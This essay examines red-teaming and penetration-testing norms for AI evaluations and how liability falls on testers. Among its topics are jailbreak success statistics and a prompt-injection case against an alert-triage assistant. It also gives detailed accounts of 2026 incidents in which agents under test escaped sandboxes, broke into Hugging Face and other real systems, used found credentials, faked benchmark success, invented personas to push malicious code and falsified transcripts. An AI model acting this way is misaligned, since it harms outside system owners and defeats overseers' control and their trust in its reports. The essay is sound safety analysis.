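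Developers have some reason to hesitate to grant deep access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or work out how to defeat the filters. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage comparable risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site work. That seems right for most grey-box access, but less clearly so for white-box access, which in the worst case might let someone reconstruct parts of the model.

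### What the instructions steer red teamers towards

Once access is settled, someone still has to tell the red teamers what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much the wording of these instructions matters. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise expected of participants and what the rules forbade. Some just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others set out categories of harm with criteria for each.

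The experiment used five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the domain, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one also named instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the 20,812 valid responses from 1 to 10, and scores of 6 or more counted as successes.

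| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The results differed by kind of harm in ways the averages don't show. As the instructions became more specific, the attack success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it dropped from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Physical harm attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broad instructions and only about 5% of the time under the more specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming something like ricin triggers refusals that vaguer requests avoid.

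Feffer and colleagues also found that changing the harm domain shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. A low success rate is therefore evidence about the instructions as well as the model. They conclude that evaluators should publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions when publishing the full text would be dangerous.

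The results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's language sometimes suggests. Most of the differences are a few percentage points, and the full statistical model, which includes the target, explains only about a tenth of the variation in success. There were only five templates, and examples and definitions came with particular ones, so something else about those templates may have caused the effects. The attackers were also AI systems following instructions written for people. The main patterns did hold when a frontier model replaced the original attacker and when it served as the target. At the least, evaluators shouldn't compare success rates from exercises with different instructions. Regardless of these results, an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody asked the red teamers to look for.

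### Defining failure by what the system is for

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* suggests a way to give AI tests an agreed end point, as network tests have. The parties list what the system must achieve or avoid, even under attack, instead of listing possible harms. The paper calls these requirements operational objectives, and defines penetration as getting the AI to defeat one of them.

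In this method, the parties first write down the objectives, then work out which of the model's behaviours affect them and how the attacker being imitated could influence those behaviours. They specify what counts as failure before any attack begins. The tester then runs each scenario, usually many times because a model's answers vary, and reports the evidence connecting the attacker's action to the failed objective.

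The paper's main example is an AI assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security team. One objective is that the assistant never downgrades or closes a serious alert without an analyst's confirmation. The imitated attacker has no password or direct access to the model, but can put text on a web page that the assistant may read while it investigates. The attacker uses this text to instruct automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. The tester first runs the case without the planted text to check that the assistant escalates the alert, then repeats it with the text. If the assistant then downgrades the alert, the attacker has defeated the system's purpose without having to break into it.

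This largely solves the problem for a system with a narrow job. The security team knows what its assistant is for, and a tester can check whether the assistant escalated an alert. The proposal does little for a general-purpose model, because the list of objectives becomes as hard to complete as the list of harms. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* rejects "the system should be safe" as too general to test, but to write more specific objectives for a model with millions of users, a developer must decide what it should do for each kind of user. The paper acknowledges that objectives depend on context and are partly normative, and leaves their specification to future research.

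The proposal also leaves open who should represent people outside the contract. Calder could adopt an objective that protects the victims of stalkers, but the method wouldn't require it to. The definition doesn't cover harm without an attacker either. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions unprompted, that would be a non-security failure under the paper's categories, and a penetration test needn't pursue it.

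Still, writing the objectives down first has some value even for a general-purpose model, because Calder and its evaluator would have to argue about what counts as harmful help before they saw the results and knew which definition suited them.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose Calder's evaluator sends the model 3,000 attack prompts and gets no harmful answer. If every prompt independently has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

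The test can't rule out a rate of one harmful answer in a thousand, although the true rate may be far lower, or zero. At one in a thousand, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Clean tries | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | about 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 63% |
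| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 1% |

To limit such an attacker to a 1% chance of success, the evaluator needs about 300 clean tries for every try the attacker can make. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which gives a bound of 0.14% per try.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the prompts in a test set are rarely independent. Many are rewordings of the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ measures how closely their outcomes agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, Calder's 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

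Reports also need to specify what they count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the harm rate per response from the published figures.

The largest gap is between the test prompts and real use, because the bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as those in the test. If all the harmful behaviour lies in an area the test barely touched, a clean result places no limit on how often it will appear after release. Kaur proves this, and it is the statistical version of the problem that the harms can't be listed.

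### Attackers who search

The 63% figure assumes that the attacker also picks prompts at random. Real attackers start with jailbreaks that worked on other models, study the refusals, change the wording and share whatever succeeds. The average harm rate matters much less to them than the weakest point they can find.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 draws harmful output half the time and the rest never do. The average harm rate is then 0.005%, and an evaluator who tries 3,000 random prompts once each has an 86% chance of seeing no harmful output. An attacker who reads the working prompt on a forum needs two tries on average.

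In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used failed attacks to learn about these rare prompts. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, which is often small but not zero even when the model normally refuses. Much of the risk lay in the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in a small test to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

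Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success in a fairly regular way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier work on an attack called Best-of-N Jailbreaking, in which the average success rate rose along a predictable curve as the number of attempts per prompt increased. Evaluators can use such curves to estimate what a patient attacker would achieve. But Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt and that they draw their prompts from the same source as the test, so their forecasts could badly underestimate an attacker who learns from each refusal.

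Evaluators can adapt as well. Kaur says that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial and shouldn't report a hundred. One such campaign can still be as informative as thousands of random prompts. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, evaluators trying to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless responses in a row to lower the odds as much. To know that a campaign is this good, evaluators have to try it on a model that they know to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack worked on them.

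Another approach is to report how much work an attack took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. This is more informative than a pass or a fail because it gives some idea of how hard an attack is. However, it measures the first attacker's effort, and anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak needs much less.

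For tasks with several stages, the result also depends on what an attacker loses by failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass four stages in order and has failed all ten test runs at each stage. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in the real world before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, it could make at least 169 if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any stage in the real world than in the test, which can't be checked from the test results. Calder's scope should therefore specify whether the imitated attacker can keep its progress between attempts.

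### Where threat modelling narrows the space

Defenders of the security approach can reply that evaluators don't need a complete list of harms, since penetration testers don't begin with a complete list of flaws. Testers ask who would attack, what that person wants and how they might get it, and then test the likely routes. If a few severe harms account for most of the danger, evaluators can do the same for those and accept some ignorance about the rest.

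This reply is strongest for cyberattacks. Security teams have long records of what real intruders do, and an evaluator can build a practice network that shows clearly whether the model got in. The reply also works fairly well for biological weapons. Specialists can divide the path to a weapon into steps, identify the ones that stop most people, and test whether the model helps with those. Few people would try, and the possible damage justifies an expensive test.

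Some evidence suggests that attention to a particular threat improves protection against it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that getting a model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, against ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributed improvements in safeguards to engineering investment, and developers have probably invested most where they could describe the threat. Even so, his team eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Nobody has good estimates of how often models give dangerous biological help, so Kaur doubts that finding none in testing would be enough to certify its absence if the true rate is very low.

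Threat modelling is much weaker for slow psychological and social harms. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months even though a judge would mark none of its answers as harmful. There may be no attacker to imitate, and the person may be glad of the company. Specialists may also disagree about when comfort becomes dependence, whereas they would seldom disagree about whether someone had broken into a server. Social effects, such as a gradual change in what a population believes, are even harder to model because they might not show up in any one user's conversations.

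The results of Feffer and colleagues suggest this difference. Naming a specific harm made attacks less successful in the physical domain and more successful in the psychological one. This may be because safeguards recognise a request about ricin more readily than a request about a particular way to harm someone psychologically. But the study scored individual responses, so it can't show what happens over months of use.

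An evaluator with 20 business days could simulate a long relationship between a chatbot and a user, but the simulated user can't become lonelier or more dependent. To measure these effects, researchers would have to follow real users for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot. Most of that work could begin only after release, when a test like Calder's would be over.

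## Tests that reach the systems of outsiders

A test can also harm outsiders while it is still running. In July and August 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed three cases in which AI models under test had attacked real computers without the owners' consent. OpenAI ran the first test, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the second, and Irregular, a security firm that works for several developers, ran the third.

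The first condition behind penetration testing's norms is that whoever gives permission owns what the tester attacks. All three tests met it on paper, because the intended targets existed only for the tests and the organisers had every right to let the models attack them. But the models went on to systems that nobody had authorised them to attack. In Dallas County, by contrast, the testers entered a building named in their contract, and the argument was over who could consent.

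### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether a model can exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran it in July on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on a computer without supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that could install software packages but had no direct internet access.

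The agents escaped and left messages for one another on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services, using credentials exposed online.

Some agents recognised that this went beyond the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another did not run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had been waiting then wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's computers. A few agents refused to take part.

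OpenAI had several chances to stop the evaluations earlier. In late May, during training, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

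Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and announced it on 16 July. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that Hugging Face's response team first tried to use an American lab's model for the defence, but switched to an open Chinese model because the first one's safeguards hindered the work. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July finally prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder.

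OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings and invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scoring them, so that they could fake a legitimate success, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions.

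The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so it can't explain why staff let the June run continue. That question matters more for rules of engagement than anything the agents wrote to each other, and OpenAI says it is still examining it.

OpenAI has since restricted its sandboxes' network access and extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to all evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

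### The AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it disabled the developers' cyber filters. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) says that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. The prompt didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

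AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert people.

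The agents began straying on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour the team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account on 4 August. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted.

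Mistakes in the prompt led some agents to believe the task had no solution within its scope, but others went outside the scope even with correct instructions. AISI says it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to avoid such behaviour.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. By then it could resume most of its work.

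### Irregular's fictional company

One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name and believed that no real company used it, but missed a little-known website with that name. The models' instructions included the simulated target's name and internal addresses. The models were told that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet.

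According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another of Irregular's exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In a third, an internal Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

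The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody at Irregular or Anthropic noticed for months. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found all three incidents within two days. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also exploited a real website. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Meta had disclosed its own case that week, and Google disclosed one in September. Irregular said it had notified all four developers in late July, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Anthropic, however, says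 it notified Irregular, and Irregular says it contained the problem after working on it with a customer.

Irregular disabled the exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its security assumptions. It also wants evaluators to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching website at any time. On 3 November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

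### How a straying model differs from a straying tester

Human testers also make mistakes about ownership. But Northvale's tester knew what the client wanted, so they left the unlisted mail server alone without needing a clause about mail servers. A tester who attacked it anyway could lose the job or face prosecution.

The models in Irregular's exercises were much less reliable at inferring what the test's organisers wanted. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but kept going, in two of them because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases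 can't show that newer models behave better.

A contract can bind the evaluator, but the model chooses its own next step, and the evaluator can't sue it or withhold its fee. The test's incentives may even encourage the model to exceed the agreed scope. A penetration tester who can't get in still gets paid for reporting that, but an ExploitGym agent passes only by producing the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack.

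Human testers and AI agents also behave differently when challenged. The men in the Iowa courthouse waited for the police and handed over a letter listing people to call. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code from AISI's test, the maintainer had no such letter or contacts, and the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

These differences are harder to fix because the model is also the subject of the evaluation. A client can hire a tester with a record of good judgement, but an evaluator often tests a model because nobody yet knows what it will do. The usual safeguards may also hide the ability the evaluator wants to measure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's system prompt and harness could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

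When Mythos 5 strayed outside the test's limits, AISI learned something about the model that a score on the simulated network would not have shown. However, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model respects limits can simulate the outside systems too, and real maintainers shouldn't have to be part of the test.

An AI agent's record of a test is also less trustworthy than a human tester's log. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases were small in scale, but evaluators should probably keep a separate record of network traffic that the model can't alter.

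### What the older clauses would have changed

Naming excluded systems would have helped less than it usually does. AISI named some, but nobody can list everything on the internet. Northvale's tester followed a better rule, that anything not listed as in scope is out of bounds. Anthropic's prompt for Irregular's exercises put no limits on where to look for the flag.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It asks for boundaries to be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left the connection open, an instruction still applies, but a false claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever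 it finds as fake. Instructions alone won't be enough, since some of OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their task. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Stop conditions would probably have made the most difference at OpenAI. If written criteria had required a halt for any unauthorised use of shared infrastructure, the on-call staff would have had to stop the run on 27 June. A restart rule might also have delayed the evaluations after 5 July until someone had connected the outage to what another team had seen in May. The 30-minute rule is a stop condition of this kind, but it depends on a monitor raising the alarm.

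Monitoring failed in different ways. OpenAI had an alert and didn't act on it firmly enough. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, so it caught the activity only after three days, through general network security. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to find rare events. Six of its 141,006 runs reached outsiders' systems, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

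Live monitoring is difficult in a cyber test because nearly everything the model does is supposed to look like an attack. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity too. Anthropic addresses this by giving the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it looks for attacks on targets outside it and ends the run when it finds one. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident.

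Prompt notice would have spared Hugging Face some work, but OpenAI could hardly give notice of an attack that it hadn't connected to its own models. It told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. AISI took six days from detecting the activity to telling OpenAI that one of its models was involved. A contract could set a deadline for that kind of notice, even if the full investigation isn't finished.

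### Isolation and found credentials

A penetration tester's contract limits what the tester may attack, and the client isn't expected to physically confine the tester. An evaluator testing a model must either have permission that covers everything the model can reach or restrict the model's access. Isolating the model is therefore a duty that one party owes the other, and someone should be named to check it. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the exercises had internet access, and a required check before each run would probably have exposed this.

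Anthropic's new conditions make a sandbox without internet access the default and require evaluators to verify it before each evaluation. Evaluators should also let the model being tested try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that the task is solvable. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its evaluation software, says every sandbox starts without internet access, though at the less strict of the two isolation levels a task can define its own network settings.

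The main objection to isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can understate what a model would do for them. AISI compromises by allowing access only when someone has justified it and controlling which destinations the agents can reach. This seems reasonable for tools that an evaluator can identify and download beforehand, but it is less satisfactory when the test measures how well a model finds things for itself. OpenAI's case also shows that a sandbox meant to be sealed can fail, so the other clauses still matter.

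Credentials need a separate rule. Northvale's tester was allowed to report a stray password but not to try it. A similar ban would have prohibited much of what the agents did to Hugging Face, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's use, during AISI's test, of a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. But a flat ban would spoil many exercises, such as Irregular's scenario, in which the model was supposed to find and use private keys. The scope therefore has to distinguish credentials that the evaluator planted from those that belong to real people, and the monitor needs a list of the planted ones.

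The published proposals say little about this. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, but an evaluator can't revoke a password that belongs to an outsider. In August, OpenAI promised to review credential handling, scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification in outside tests. It also promised to convene institutes, evaluators and other developers.

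Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI said it would take part, but the paper does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. In October, AISI proposed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. For now, evaluators follow these clauses mainly at a developer's request or by their own choice.

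### Owners who never consented

A penetration tester's client can ask a supplier for consent, but Irregular could not have asked a company it didn't know existed. Testers can't get consent from such outsiders beforehand, so any duty to them has to consist of keeping models away from their systems and remedying any harm afterwards. Legal liability for that harm is a separate question.

Outsiders also don't negotiate the contract, and the parties to it may both prefer to keep an incident quiet. Irregular held back its public account until all the affected customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. It says the affected parties had been notified, but other companies using the same kind of test had less to learn from in the meantime. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators cover isolation, checks before the test, scope and monitoring. They don't include a duty to tell outsiders,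 although Anthropic did tell them in July.

In the earlier example, Calder and its evaluator agreed to "an isolated practice network" without specifying who would check the isolation. They might now add terms like these to their agreement, which are invented but draw on the three incidents.

| Term | What the parties agree |
| --- | --- |
| Isolation | The evaluator checks for outside connections before every run and sends Calder the result |
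| Way out | The model may end a run by reporting that the task looks impossible, and the evaluator records this separately from a failure |
| Credentials | The model may use only those planted in the practice network; if it finds others, the run stops and the evaluator warns their owner |
| Stop and restart | Any contact with an outside system ends all similar runs; only someone outside the test team may approve a restart |
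| Notice | Whichever party learns of the contact tells the other and the system's owner within 24 hours, even if the cause is unknown |
| Help | The owner receives the relevant logs and a named technical contact, and confidentiality terms may not delay this |

The logs would need some preparation, because transcripts can contain a developer's secrets or another victim's passwords. Irregular recommends deciding in advance how organisations will share the logs. The notice term also depends on somebody being able to find the owner and get an answer. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

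## Legal liability and legal protection of testers

A penetration tester who makes a mistake may face criminal charges or a claim for damages, and someone has to pay the legal fees and any compensation. The client's permission normally removes the basis for a hacking charge, and the client can promise not to sue, but it can't waive the rights of an outsider whose systems the tester damages. The two testers arrested in the Iowa courthouse waited more than six years for compensation, none of which came from their client.

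### Hacking laws in the United States and Britain

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), lists its main offences, which include intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtaining information, and knowingly sending code and thereby intentionally causing damage. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Victims can also sue, normally if their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

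The CFAA also applies to people who exceed the permission they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited this provision to people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. The provision does not cover someone who uses permitted access for a bad purpose, as the police officer in that case did when he looked up a license plate for money. A tester with a password for a client's ticket database therefore risks a charge by entering the payroll database, but not by reading ticket records out of curiosity. The court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can close off part of a computer.

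Britain's equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution need not prove damage or a bad motive. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the impairment was intended or reckless. Access is authorised only if someone entitled to control it has consented, so the norm that permission must come from the right person is also part of the criminal law. If the tester hired by Northvale, the fictional bus company, honestly believed that the unlisted mail server belonged to the client, the tester would lack the knowledge that section 1 requires. The tester could not use this defence for any access after finding out who owns the server.

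American testers may also face liability under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a medical device to study its code may therefore violate the ban, even if they own the device. The Act has a narrow exception for security testing with the owner's permission. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has also granted a broader exemption for good-faith security research, which the Copyright Office reviews every three years. The exemption covers bypassing the measures but not distributing tools for doing so.

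### Promises not to prosecute

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to protect that kind of device or service or its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. The department also said it would not bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms of service, for example by embellishing a dating profile.

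The policy gives testers useful but limited protection. It covers only federal prosecutors' charging decisions, and the department could withdraw it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who brought the charges in Iowa, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

British reform has been slower. The Home Secretary announced a review of the Computer Misuse Act in 2021, according to SCL. According to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a statutory defence, parliamentarians have since proposed one several times and withdrawn it, including in February 2026 after assurances from ministers. The defence would mainly help researchers who look for flaws uninvited and firms that enter criminals' servers to study their attacks. Hired testers with valid consent don't need it.

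In May 2026 the government put the reform into a planned National Security Bill, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. People briefed on the details soon described a very narrow defence in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the workforce, had this accreditation.

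Researchers would also have to carry out the tests personally, which fits poorly with supervising junior staff or using automated tools. The proposal didn't address work done by AI agents. The Home Office said it was still refining its plans. If this version became law, most researchers' legal position would not change.

### Who pays when a test goes wrong

The contract usually divides the financial risk between the client and the tester. The client may promise to cover the tester's losses from outsiders' claims over permitted work, while the tester promises to cover the client's losses from claims over work outside the scope. These promises are called indemnities. A liability cap limits what the parties can recover from each other, often to the fee or a multiple of it. Professional insurance, called errors and omissions cover in the United States, pays claims that the tester's work was negligent,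 up to the policy's limit.

Suppose Northvale pays £20,000 for its test, accepts the risk that permitted attacks will crash its systems, and agrees to cap the tester's liability at £100,000. How much the tester owed for a mistake would then depend on whom it harmed and whether the tester had stayed within the scope.

| What happens | Who probably pays |
| --- | --- |
| A permitted attack crashes the ticket website, and Northvale loses £250,000 in sales | Northvale, which accepted that risk |
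| A forbidden denial-of-service attack causes the same loss | The tester or its insurer pays £100,000, and Northvale bears the rest |
| Permitted work disrupts another company, which makes a claim against the tester | Northvale, if it gave an indemnity and can afford to honour it |
| The tester damages the supplier's payment system, which the scope excluded | The tester, and the cap doesn't apply because the supplier never agreed to it |

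A careful client might insist that the cap not apply when the tester goes outside the scope. The supplier could also have trouble recovering its losses, because English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases.

Testers need clear criminal law even when they have insurance, because policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes. When one British researcher told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network, the officer replied that prosecutors would consider the public interest. According to The Record, researchers and industry groups say that nobody can get professional insurance or instruct colleagues on the basis of such assurances.

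Many American courts won't enforce a liability cap against a party guilty of fraud or gross negligence, so a client that wants more than the cap may allege one of these. In 2015 the casino operator Affinity Gaming sued Trustwave, a security firm it had hired to investigate a theft of card data, for fraud and gross negligence, among other claims. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had wrongly declared the breach contained, and that another firm's penetration test later found suspicious activity. Trustwave disputed this.

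Outsiders have a harder time holding an assessor liable because they have no contract with it. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave over the theft of card data from Target's shops. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems and missed the weaknesses. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave, and both banks dropped their claims within about a week. The withdrawal left open whether an assessor owes any duty to card-issuing banks. To argue that it does, an outsider would first have to find out what the assessor had agreed to do, which is usually confidential.

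### Why account bans matter more for AI research

Someone who jailbreaks a public chatbot is using an interface that the developer has opened to everyone. After *Van Buren*, it is hard to describe this as entering a closed part of a computer. A prompt that extracts another user's data or runs code on the developer's server would come closer. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Kumar, discusses this uncertainty and a call by 23 AI experts in March 2024 for legal and technical protections for researchers. The Justice Department's policy helps only partly because it covers security flaws, and biased advice from a chatbot may not count as one.

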